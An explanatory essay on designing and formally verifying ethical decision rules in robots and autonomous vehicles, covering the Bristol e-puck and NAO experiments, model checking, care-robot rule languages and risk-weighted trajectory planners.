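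Vanderelst and Winfield consider malicious hacking the most serious risk. In their nightmare scenario, an attacker changes the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars at once.

### What protection would change

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the ethical rules, or making the robot check them against a secure server. In their 2016 preprint of the paper, a failed check disables the robot, but in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot keeps running without them.

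Shutting down may be acceptable for a robot in a hospital corridor but not for a car on a motorway. Letting a robot carry on without the rules means an ordinary network fault could leave a care robot working with no ethical check. The researchers also concede that encryption and authentication probably wouldn't deter the most determined attackers, who might steal the keys.

Even a perfect check would confirm only that the robot has the rules its manufacturer approved. It wouldn't reveal a typo that was there from the start, a dishonest manufacturer, or false information about which button wins.

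After an accident, a data recorder could help investigators tell these causes apart. On his blog, Winfield describes a staged accident in which a volunteer played a resident found injured on the floor while a Pepper robot, which should have called for help, wandered about. Two investigators who didn't know the plot inspected the robot, interviewed witnesses and studied data from its "ethical black box", which serves the same purpose as an aircraft's. They correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. This single pilot suggests that a recorder is useful even when witnesses are unreliable. If the recorder also stored each prediction and score, investigators could see whether the robot had predicted the harm and still selected the action that led to it.

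A recorder helps only after somebody has been hurt. Its main value is in preventing the next accident, which requires manufacturers to share what they learn. Winfield lobbied for mandatory incident reporting, which became part of a call to action from a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI in February 2025. He has also co-drafted standards on ethical risk assessment and transparency, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

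### Whether ethical robots are special

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that any robot can be hacked. They argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because a few rules govern their behaviour, while turning an ordinary robot into a weapon takes much more work. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because it included no robot without an Ethical Layer for comparison.

The claim also looks too narrow. An ordinary delivery robot that predicts where pedestrians will walk and gives a high cost to hitting them has the same weakness, though nobody would call it an ethical robot. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) distinguish between machines that behave acceptably and machines that reason about ethical problems. They imagine a system that estimates patients' blood sugar from camera images and offers insulin when the estimate reaches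 a fixed level. The estimate is difficult, but the ethical part is one trivial rule. The shell-game robot is similar, because nearly all of its ability lies in predicting what the H-robot will do. Engineers have many other reasons to build robots that predict people.

A robot with no explicit rules can still be dangerous. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the same pouring movement can fill a mug or scald a child's hand, and that no factory test can predict what a model trained on internet data will do with an unfamiliar object. An Ethical Layer keeps the rules in one place, which helps an attacker but also makes the rules easier to inspect.

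Still, an Ethical Layer adds some risk. It can override everything else the robot is doing, and it may make the robot approach people whom an ordinary controller would avoid. A robot that predicts how people will respond to advice, and not just where they will move, also has more ways to exploit them.

The layer is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it adds, compared with the same robots without it. Suppose the layer lets 10,000 care robots each prevent one injury every ten years, or 1,000 a year, and a successful attack on the fleet would injure 5,000 people. If the attack would be impossible without the layer, the layer is worth having only if attacks happen less than once every five years. But if the attacker could injure 4,000 people without the layer, it adds only 1,000 injuries per attack, and it is worth having if attacks happen less than once a year. Vanderelst and Winfield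 don't estimate either the benefit or the added harm.

### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield agreed in *Ethical robots* (Robohub, 2013) that we have a duty to try to build moral machines. The 2016 preprint still advocated ethical robots, but warned that they would make malpractice more likely without governance backed by law. By February 2018, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he was no longer sure that the benefits outweighed the risks. Even with strong governance, he wrote, the danger of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raised very serious doubts about using such ethics in safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

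Winfield went further in the title of his June 2025 talk at Cranfield University, where he wrote that we "probably shouldn't" make an ethical robot. He also told the audience that the ethics of the people who design and use robots is a much more pressing concern than ethics for robots.

None of this is an argument against the research. In his part of the 2019 paper with Poulsen, Winfield treats ethical robots as a scientific experiment on whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and is sceptical about using them in the real world. Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019) takes a similar view in reply to Amanda Sharkey, who would keep robots away from ethical decisions. It supports continuing the research for what it may reveal about ethics, but not using the robots to make decisions.

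Two of Winfield's 2019 co-authors give replies that are harder to answer. Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who hands it to an autonomous machine hands over the moral role too. Ben Byford adds that people often can't react quickly enough to take the decision back, for example in a driverless car. If they are right, leaving out the Ethical Layer still leaves moral choices to the car, because its ordinary code determines whom it endangers. Winfield's case is therefore stronger against automating such tasks than against adding an Ethical Layer to a machine that already does them.

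## Formal verification of the robot's ethical choices

Testers can easily miss a small coding error, such as the weight of 1,111 mistyped as 111. *Model checking* looks for such errors with a program that examines every state the decision code can reach. The program either confirms that a stated property holds in all of them or produces a case where it fails.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between two routes, and its simulation labels each one harmful or harmless. The proof must show that the robot never takes a route labelled harmful when the other is labelled harmless. The labels can combine in only four ways, so the model checker runs the code on all four. But the proof doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If the simulation labels the short corridor harmless while the man on crutches is coming along it, the robot will knock him over and the proof will still be valid. Bremner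 and colleagues say that in an unpredictable world, nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

### The e-puck's choice as a declarative program

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the e-puck's consequence engine, originally in Python, so that a model checker for Java programs could examine it. Their version is declarative, so the programmer states what counts as the best choice instead of listing steps for calculating it. The programmer supplies a severity for each outcome, such as a fall or a collision, and an order of precedence, with humans before robots. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for robots. If several remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

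This is closer to the rule in the hole example than to the e-puck's real code, but unlike that rule, it breaks ties by comparing the danger to the robot.

Model checking needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid and put the hole in the middle. The robot and two people began lined up at one edge of the grid. In each round, the robot could jump anywhere on the grid, while each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

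Formal verification showed that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not show that nobody ever falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. It did show that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she never falls in. This held for both people, even when both were in danger at once. The robot always moved to the far corner first, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second person, so the property did not require the robot to save her.

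Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first person never fell in, and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. At least one person therefore always survived on the grid, and both survived about 28 per cent of the time, whereas the physical e-puck had saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid. The simulated robot can reach any square in one step, so it can't fail as the e-puck did, by losing time turning back and forth.

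They then removed the grid and checked the engine by itself. They gave it four actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. In all 65,536 resulting cases, the engine selected an action that would drop the human into the hole only if the other three would too. It selected an action that would drop the robot into the hole only if each alternative would also drop the robot in, or would make the human fall or collide.

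The second result shows that the ordering makes the robot drive into a hole to avoid bumping into somebody, even at low speed. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express an exception for cases where the outcome is very bad for the robot but only mildly bad for people.

A proof that holds for one person may also fail when several are present, because the engine adds up severities within each tier. With the earlier scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, colliding with three people scores 12, so the engine would let one person fall instead.

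### A NAO that compares outcomes by rule

The grid's results had differed so much from the experiments that the researchers concluded it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code that is mixed in with the rest of a Python program. For the next NAO controller, Bremner and colleagues wrote the ethical module with a Python library in which the programmer states beliefs and rules explicitly. Software then automatically translated that module into a form the model checker could use.

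The controller has four parts. A simulator predicts where both robots will end up under each task that the ordinary controller proposes, and reports the distances without combining them into a score. If every proposed task leaves the H-robot too close to danger, the ethical module calls a planner. The planner adds three points on the H-robot's path, starting with the earliest one the A-robot can reach in time. The ethical module then compares all the tasks, and an event recorder logs what happened.

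For each task, let *h* be the H-robot's predicted distance from danger, *d* the A-robot's distance from the place it was told to go, and *r* the A-robot's own distance from danger. In most of the tests, the module treated everything beyond 1.5 m from danger as equally safe, and it counted the A-robot as having arrived within 0.5 m of its goal. One can express this by capping the distances:

H = min(*h*, 1.5), D = max(*d*, 0.5), R = min(*r*, 1.5)

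Task 1 is then better than task 2 if:

- H₁ > H₂, or
- H₁ = H₂ and D₁ < D₂, or
- H₁ = H₂, D₁ = D₂ and R₁ > R₂.

The three lines are Asimov's three laws, in sequence. The second line does not apply when nobody has given the robot an order. Bremner and colleagues state the thresholds pair by pair, with the same result, but the capped distances make it easy to see that the comparisons can't form a cycle, in which route A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A tolerance of 0.1 between pairs of routes did allow such cycles.

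The rule also avoids the weakness in the numerical NAO's published formula, which scored a rescue right beside the danger no higher than letting the H-robot reach the danger. Here the first line of the rule selects the rescue, so the other two lines are not used.

Two optional rules settle the remaining ties. If the H-robot is close to danger, the A-robot takes the shortest walk, because NAOs sometimes fall over. If the H-robot is still far away, the A-robot chooses the point where it would wait longest, which leaves more room for error in the predicted times.

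### Five tests with physical robots

The arena was much the same as before, with A now dangerous and B safe. The H-robot walked at about 2 cm a second and the A-robot at about 4.

| Test | A-robot's goal | H-robot | What settles the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A | Stands still | Third Law | Goes to B |
| Obedience | A, by order | Stands still | Second Law | Goes to A |
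| Rescue | B | Walks to A | First Law leaves two blocking points, and the Third picks the one further from A | Blocks the H-robot, then goes to B |
| Rescue against an order | A, by order | Walks to A | First Law overrides the order | Blocks the H-robot, then goes to A |
| Rescue with the extra rules | B | Walks to A | Two blocking points tie on the laws, and the longer wait decides | Blocks the H-robot, then goes to B |

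The A-robot behaved as the rules require in all five. Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each and describe it as representative of several, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

In the ordinary rescue, the simulator predicted the travel times incorrectly, and the A-robot reached the H-robot from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The rescue still worked because the module kept replanning and the H-robot stopped as soon as the A-robot came close. With the extra rules, the A-robot got onto the path in time, but it blocked the H-robot much closer to the danger.

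For that last change, the researchers had to add a new rule and lower the danger threshold from 1.5 m to 1 m. At 1.5 m, the robot would have followed the Third Law and chosen the point further from A, regardless of waiting time. The robot's ethics therefore depend as much on the thresholds as on the order of the laws, as Bremner and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the proofs cover

The model checker doesn't calculate any distances. For each pair of tasks and each law, it tries all three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. Bremner and colleagues proved three properties:

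1. The chosen task never leaves the human in more danger than the alternative would.
2. If the chosen task takes the robot further from where it was told to go, the alternative would have put the human in more danger.
3. If the chosen task is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative would have been worse for the human or for obedience.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if task 1 ranks above task 2 and task 2 ranks above task 3, task 1 also ranks above task 3. This cut the search to 1.7 million states, and each proof took about three days.

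They needed the same assumption to prove that the robot always selects a task. Without it, the model checker produced circular comparisons in which no task beat all the others, so the module selected none. The assumption is reasonable for distances, and they support it with an informal proof on paper.

In the physical rescue, the robot compared five tasks: the two tables and the planner's three points. Two tasks can produce 27 combinations of results across the three laws, three tasks can produce 19,683, and five can produce about 200 trillion. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. A better reason is that the chosen task has to beat each of the others separately, so the guarantee for pairs should extend to any number of tasks. The model checker did not test this argument either.

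Verification also depends on someone specifying the right property. In the published article, the formula for the First Law reverses the comparison, which would mean that the chosen task is never the safer one for the human. This is presumably a misprint, since the model checker would have rejected that property and the accompanying text gives the intended meaning. A wrong property that happened to be true would be harder to notice, because the model checker would accept it.

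Even a correct proof of the decision code doesn't cover the cameras, the simulator, the list of options or the robot's legs. Suppose the decision code is perfect, the predictions are right 95 per cent of the time, and the robot then arrives in time in 90 per cent of cases. It would rescue about 86 per cent of people. Raising that figure would take improvements outside the proof, such as a faster robot.

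Bremner and colleagues mention one partial remedy, a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions while the robot runs. If an assumption does not hold, the monitor can at least detect that the proof no longer applies.

### The event recorder

The recorder in the NAO controller stores the robots' positions, each task considered and its predicted distances. It also stores the module's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison. Each entry has a timestamp. Bremner and colleagues used these logs to reconstruct every decision in the five tests.

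For the rescue from the side, an investigator could compare the predicted positions with the tracked ones and see that the robot predicted the timing wrongly but chose correctly given that prediction. The recorder can't show a hazard that the robot never sensed, so investigators would still need witnesses or other cameras.

### Ordering rules compared with numerical scores

A log entry showing that one task beat another on human safety is easier to understand than a score of 1.00 against 0.08. This is partly due to presentation, because a numerical controller could also log each term of its score separately. Bremner and colleagues didn't test their logs on readers. Krarup and colleagues ran a user study on explanations of robot plans and found that the explanations helped people understand the ethical principle behind a plan. Explanations of why the robot did one thing rather than another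 worked better in some circumstances.

An explicit rule also lets readers work out surprising results by hand. Suppose the H-robot orders the A-robot to go to the dangerous table and then walks there itself, and the A-robot could block it at either of two points that would keep the H-robot equally safe. Under the printed rule, the A-robot should choose the point nearer the danger, because that point is closer to its ordered destination and the rule ranks obedience above the A-robot's own safety.

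Bremner and colleagues abandoned the numerical score partly because arbitrary numbers make the model checker's search enormous. Even three options with harm scores to three decimal places give a billion combinations. This problem is specific to exhaustive search. A few lines of algebra prove that a weight must exceed M/d to override the task, and that result covers infinitely many scores. The NAO's rule also compares numbers, and the researchers made the search finite by giving the model checker only the results of the comparisons. They could do the same with a single score, but would then prove only that the robot picks the option with the highest score. The proof would not check the formula for the score, which would contain all the ethics.

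Both methods have trouble with harms that differ in severity. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries count as much as one death. A strict ordering avoids this equivalence, but it makes a robot destroy itself to avoid a bump. For risk-based decisions, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) combines fuzzy methods, which allow for degrees, with Petri nets, which describe processes mathematically in a form engineers can verify.

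Neither method resolves ties by itself. The e-puck dithered between two people, and the NAO's module would pick nothing if two tasks were exactly equal on every measure. The extra rules make exact ties unlikely, but they don't determine which person to save, because the NAO's rule contains a distance for only one human. Bremner and colleagues report no trial with two H-robots. Like the e-puck's module, the NAO's makes a new decision every second, so it might well dither too.

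### Two meanings of "correct"

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish proving that a program applies its stated ethical theory correctly from proving that it behaves acceptably in particular scenarios. Their main example is a smart home they had helped to program, which refused to evacuate people from a fire.

The house was programmed to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results. One of its conditions is that a bad result must not be the means to a good one. The programmers assigned a utility of −1 to having the lights on, because of the electricity used, and a utility of 10 to people's safety. At night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was therefore a bad means to a good end, so the principle ruled out the evacuation. A weighted sum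 would have given 10 − 1 = 9 and allowed the evacuation.

The program had applied the theory correctly. Its makers couldn't agree on a solution when they first published the system, but they now lean towards attaching the −1 to the electricity consumed. Consumption results from the lights being on and doesn't help anybody leave, so the evacuation becomes permissible. It is worrying that whether the house evacuates people from a fire depends on such a small change in where the −1 is attached.

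Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough. Each line of the model looked reasonable, and many people would have approved it. They class the proofs about the NAO as the first kind and say these did not establish whether Asimov's ordering matched anyone's values.

The example of the second kind is an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its policy puts people first, then animals, the aircraft and property. It may have up to four places to land: a field with people in it, a field with power lines, a public road and an empty field. The model checker tried the possible combinations and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft uses the road only when no empty field is available. The policy treats the road and the power lines as equally bad because both put property at risk, so preferring one to the other would require another rule.

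Checking scenarios would have exposed the smart home's failure at once. It works less well for dilemmas such as the runaway train, where people disagree about the right answer, and it covers only situations that somebody thought to include. Checking that choices match an ethical theory covers all the modelled situations but won't reveal that the theory itself is bad. A care robot should have to pass both kinds of check, starting with the scenarios, because few people will dispute that a smart home should evacuate its occupants during a fire.

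### Later rules for care robots

Much of the newer work uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns and take the form "if this happens, do that, unless...". *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that helps lawyers, ethicists and others without technical training write such rules and find faults in them before anyone builds a robot to follow them. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes another logical approach, by Ghosh and Smith, which classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then uses model checking.

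Some of these proofs cover timing as well as choice. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistive robot whose engineers mistakenly let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification tool found a sequence in which a person is on the floor while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three units of time pass before the robot abandons the cooking, and two more before the person agrees to a call for help. Other tools can automatically translate a verified design into code, but the timing guarantee still depends on the real robot moving as fast as the model assumes.

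In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) apply ethical rules while the robot is running. One of their nine rules concerns a patient doing rehabilitation exercises. If she stops, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she has done too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. There is another exception for when she has already been encouraged, and one for when she has physical problems, in which case the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the last one listed takes priority.

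The system produced the expected response in all 750 randomly generated cases, taking 76 milliseconds on average. The test software ran on a physical Turtlebot 4, but with simulated sensor readings and actions, so the robot could not misperceive a patient or move too slowly. De Sanctis and colleagues also report a proof of concept on a real robot. They derived the expected responses from the rules, so the 750 cases test the implementation and not the rules. Four experts reviewed the rules, but all were computer-science researchers who had published on such rules, and nurses and patients might have objected to different things.

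*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) is about a robot that receives conflicting requests from two people. In tests with ten fictional users and a simulated robot, the results matched the expected ones in all 90 cases.

### When the predictions are uncertain

The NAO's rule compares one predicted outcome per task, as if the prediction were certain. Kolker and colleagues say that earlier methods for ranking plans by ethical principles share this assumption. They instead use *hypothetical retrospection*, the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's idea of imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) applied it to single choices, and their 2025 version handles sequences of actions.

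In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. He has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits, and his delivery comes in two hours, so he has a 16 per cent chance of surviving if he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he takes the insulin.

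An outcome counts as regrettable if another choice could have ended better and had better prospects beforehand. If Hal waits and dies, the outcome is regrettable because he should have stolen. A death after he steals is not regrettable, because waiting had worse prospects. The planner adds up the probabilities of each choice's regrettable outcomes and picks the choice with the lowest total. Counting only deaths, the total is 0.84 for waiting and 0 for stealing, so Hal steals.

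The result changes if the planner also has an absolute rule against stealing and ranks it equally with saving lives. Stealing then scores at least 1 because it breaks the rule however it turns out, so Hal waits. The method considers only how likely a regret is, not how serious, so a certain theft outweighs an 84 per cent chance of death. The people responsible for the system can prevent this by ranking lives above property, which blocks the objection to stealing.

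Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version of the story on a laptop, where each plan took less than a tenth of a second to compute. They supplied all the probabilities themselves, but a robot would have to estimate them from what it could see of Hal and Carla.

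## Road vehicles: ethical rules as costs and constraints

A car travelling at 50 km/h would go about 7 metres between decisions if it chose an action only every half second, as the e-puck did. Control engineers often use *model predictive control* instead, which repeatedly optimises a sequence of actions over a short predicted future and carries out only the first. This method can include both penalties and hard constraints.

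### Planning three seconds ahead

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a controller of this kind. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Ten times a second, their controller goes through these steps:

1. It reads the car's position, heading and speed.
2. A simple model of the car predicts where any series of steering and acceleration commands would take it over the next 3 seconds, in 30 steps of a tenth of a second.
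3. An optimiser adjusts all 30 pairs of commands together to make the total cost as low as it can.
4. The car carries out only the first pair.
5. The controller starts again from wherever the car has got to.

At 50 km/h, each plan covers about 42 metres of road, and the car moves 1.4 metres before the next plan. The optimiser starts each search from the previous plan, shifted along by one step. This should keep the car passing an obstacle on the side already chosen, whereas the e-puck did not retain its previous decisions and switched back and forth between options.

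In its simplest form, the cost only measures how well the car drives. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example with two terms:

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler and lets the car stray further from the path. A soft constraint adds a penalty to this task cost:

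total cost = task cost + w × violation

The violation is how much the plan breaks a rule, such as how far the car goes over a line, and w is its weight.

### When a weight works as well as a prohibition

Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane. Let x be the distance in metres that the car moves to the left to pass it. The passengers would be most comfortable with 2 metres, so the task cost is (x − 2)². Beyond 1 metre, the car crosses a double yellow line, and the total cost is (x − 2)² plus a weight w times the distance over the line.

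The table shows how far over the line the optimal plan takes the car. In the last column, the penalty is the weight times the square of that distance, as in many controllers.

| Weight | Distance over the line, plain penalty | Distance over the line, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 m |
| 9 | 0 | 0.10 m |
| 99 | 0 | 0.01 m |

With the plain penalty, any weight of 2 or more keeps the car behind the line, exactly as a hard constraint would. Engineers call this an *exact penalty*. The critical weight is the rate at which the task cost falls as the car starts to cross, which here is 2 per metre. This rate is the constraint's *multiplier*. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states the general condition that the weight must be at least as large as the multiplier. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking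 using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) adds the condition that a plan obeying the constraint must exist. With the squared penalty, the car always crosses the line slightly, because the first few millimetres add almost nothing to the penalty.

A weight of 2 is enough here, despite the earlier result that no finite weight can enforce a priority rule when harm varies continuously, because a tiny crossing brings only a tiny gain in comfort. Suppose instead that crossing by 1 cm lets the car pass a van it would otherwise wait behind, and that waiting carries a penalty of 10. The weight then has to exceed 10/0.01 = 1,000. A weight that keeps the car behind the line on one street may therefore be too small on another.

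*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives the theorem for convex problems, in which any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. Driving around an obstacle isn't a convex problem, because mixing a path to its left equally with a path to its right gives a path straight into it. An optimiser that improves its plan in small steps can end up with a path on the worse side, even when the weights are right.

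Suppose that the car is going too fast to stop and has to move 1.4 metres to clear the van. No plan obeys both rules, so the weights determine what the car does. Let the weight for hitting the van be nine times the weight for crossing the line, and ignore comfort. With plain penalties, the car moves the full 1.4 metres and misses the van. With squared penalties, it moves 1.36 metres, so it both breaks the traffic law and scrapes the van. Raising the ratio to 99 still leaves it 4 mm short.

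Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squared penalties because their optimiser found solutions more reliably with them. They acknowledge that small violations then incur almost no penalty, even when the rule concerns safety. A designer can compensate by adding a safety margin round the van, so that a violation of a few centimetres stays within the margin.

### Duties as constraints, traffic laws as costs

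Chris Gerdes's group at Stanford applied this mathematics to ethics. Gerdes and Thornton compared cost functions to consequentialism and constraints to *deontological* ethics, which judges acts by whether they follow duties or rules. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) brought to the engineering literature the idea of treating some duties as constraints and others as weighted costs.

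Gerdes and Thornton make avoiding collisions a constraint. They could instead make a collision a million times more costly than a jerk of the steering wheel, but weights that far apart can upset the calculation and produce sudden or extreme commands. A trade-off would also hide an obvious priority, since the car should avoid a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer. When no plan satisfies every constraint, they soften the constraints and use the weights to rank them, in an order modelled on Asimov's laws:

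1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding one would break the first rule.
3. It should not hit anything else, unless avoiding it would break the first or second rule.

These rules refer to collisions instead of harm because a car can detect an obstacle much more reliably than it can predict an injury. They also leave out Asimov's duty not to allow harm through inaction. The Bristol A-robot left its route to save somebody else, but a car with these rules need not enter an accident that would not otherwise involve it. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that the car will sometimes cause expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, and think society might accept this in return for a clear rule.

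They treat traffic laws as costs because human drivers do. Drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car, and few expect a ticket for going slightly over the speed limit. A car that never crossed the line or exceeded the limit might hold up everyone behind it.

Their simulations show the difference on a two-lane road with a shoulder, where something blocks the car's lane. With hard constraints on both edges of the lane, the car stops and stays there, adding to the obstruction for other drivers. With a low weight on crossing the centre line, it passes on the left if nothing is coming. If the road ahead is hidden, the designer can keep that weight high and lower the weight on entering the shoulder, so that the car passes on the right.

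Gerdes and Thornton also point out that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had a red button that returned control to the driver. The button puts human commands above the car's judgement about safety, which reverses the order of Asimov's first two laws. They leave open whether a car that predicts an imminent crash should return control to a driver who may have been reading.

### What the Stanford vehicles did

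The group also ran such controllers on real vehicles. In her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) reports experiments in which an autonomous vehicle with a predictive steering controller met an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. She compared design choices for following the path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying traffic law.

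New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* describes three behaviours that the group demonstrated on video. If the controller treats the line as a strict constraint, the car stops. If the controller allows the car to cross but keeps the violation small, the car passes as close to the obstacle as possible, which Thornton said would be very uncomfortable for the passenger. With more weight on comfort, the car moves well into the other lane to leave plenty of room. The second behaviour breaks the law and still makes the passenger uncomfortable, so minimising a violation isn't always sensible when the car has to commit one.

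In HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?*, a reporter watched a driverless dune buggy on a closed street approach traffic cones and sawhorses that represented a road crew. The buggy swerved at the last moment and nearly hit the cones. This resembles the compromise that squared penalties produce, but the reporter doesn't say what penalties the buggy used, and a late swerve could also come from a short prediction horizon. Both news reports show that these choices visibly change how a physical vehicle drives, but they don't show how reliably, and neither gives speeds, clearances or weights.

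Thornton also tested speed control at a pedestrian crossing, in real time on a closed course. The controller tracked the probability that the pedestrian would cross and chose its acceleration accordingly. The double-yellow-line tests largely avoided this kind of uncertainty because they used traffic cones, which stay where they are put.

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he says that an automated vehicle should break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision, such as crossing the line to avoid a bicycle. He adds that this is largely consistent with the law. Taken literally, this would make a car wait behind a double-parked van, because once it has stopped safely there is no collision to avoid. In the 2016 chapter, the driver's wish to get moving could justify crossing the line. The later view always ranks traffic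 law above mobility, so no weight on the passenger's time could change the result.

### Sharing out the risk

The Stanford rules all specify which collisions to avoid, but cars mostly face small chances of a collision. Giving a cyclist more room, for example, slightly lowers the risk to the cyclist but slightly raises the risk to the passengers if the car has to move towards oncoming traffic. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a planner that compares these risks.

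They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, which gives the probability. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed:

change in A's speed = (mass of B / combined mass) × speed of impact

Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while moving 30 km/h faster than she is, and she and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The collision changes her speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. An S-shaped curve fitted to American crash records then converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury. There are separate curves for people inside vehicles and for people on foot or on bicycles.

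The planner generates many possible paths and sorts them into four levels of validity. It chooses from a lower level only when the higher ones are empty. One test for the top level is a *maximum acceptable risk*, so a car will stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed it. Within a level, the planner compares valid paths by a weighted sum of costs for risk, travel time and comfort. If no path is valid, it compares them by risk alone.

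The cost for risk combines four principles:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk of all the road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- J_R is a discount for risks to people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

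The exponent in J_M keeps remote possibilities from dominating the cost. A possible harm of 0.5, raised to the tenth power, adds only about 0.001.

The published formulas contain two errors that matter to anyone who reuses them. The last term of the combined formula repeats J_B, though the text makes clear that it should be J_R. The definition of J_R also omits the division by the number of road users that appears in J_B. Without that division, when there are four road users, the car could reduce this part of its cost by endangering anyone more than 25 per cent responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues intended the opposite. They released their code, so readers can check what the planner does.

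The equality term has an inherent problem: it can make the planner prefer a path that endangers one person and helps nobody. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.05. With weights of 1, the average of 0.03 and the difference of 0.04 add up to 0.07. A second path leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.05 and raises the passenger's to 0.05. The average is then 0.05 and the difference is zero, so the total is 0.05. If the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, the planner prefers the second. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The problem arises with any number of road users whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, as it was in the tests by Geisslinger and colleagues, who used equal weights.

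The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical and selfish planners both produced lower risks than the standard one for everybody. The car's risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other road users' risks were clearly lower, especially those of pedestrians and cyclists. So levelling down seems to have had little effect on the passengers in these simulations. Pedestrians and cyclists still carried more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more.

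Geisslinger and colleagues chart the sizes of these changes but give no percentages. The evidence from simulated accidents is weaker than the evidence from predicted risk. For road users outside the car, total harm was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated people also followed fixed paths without reacting to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility discount.

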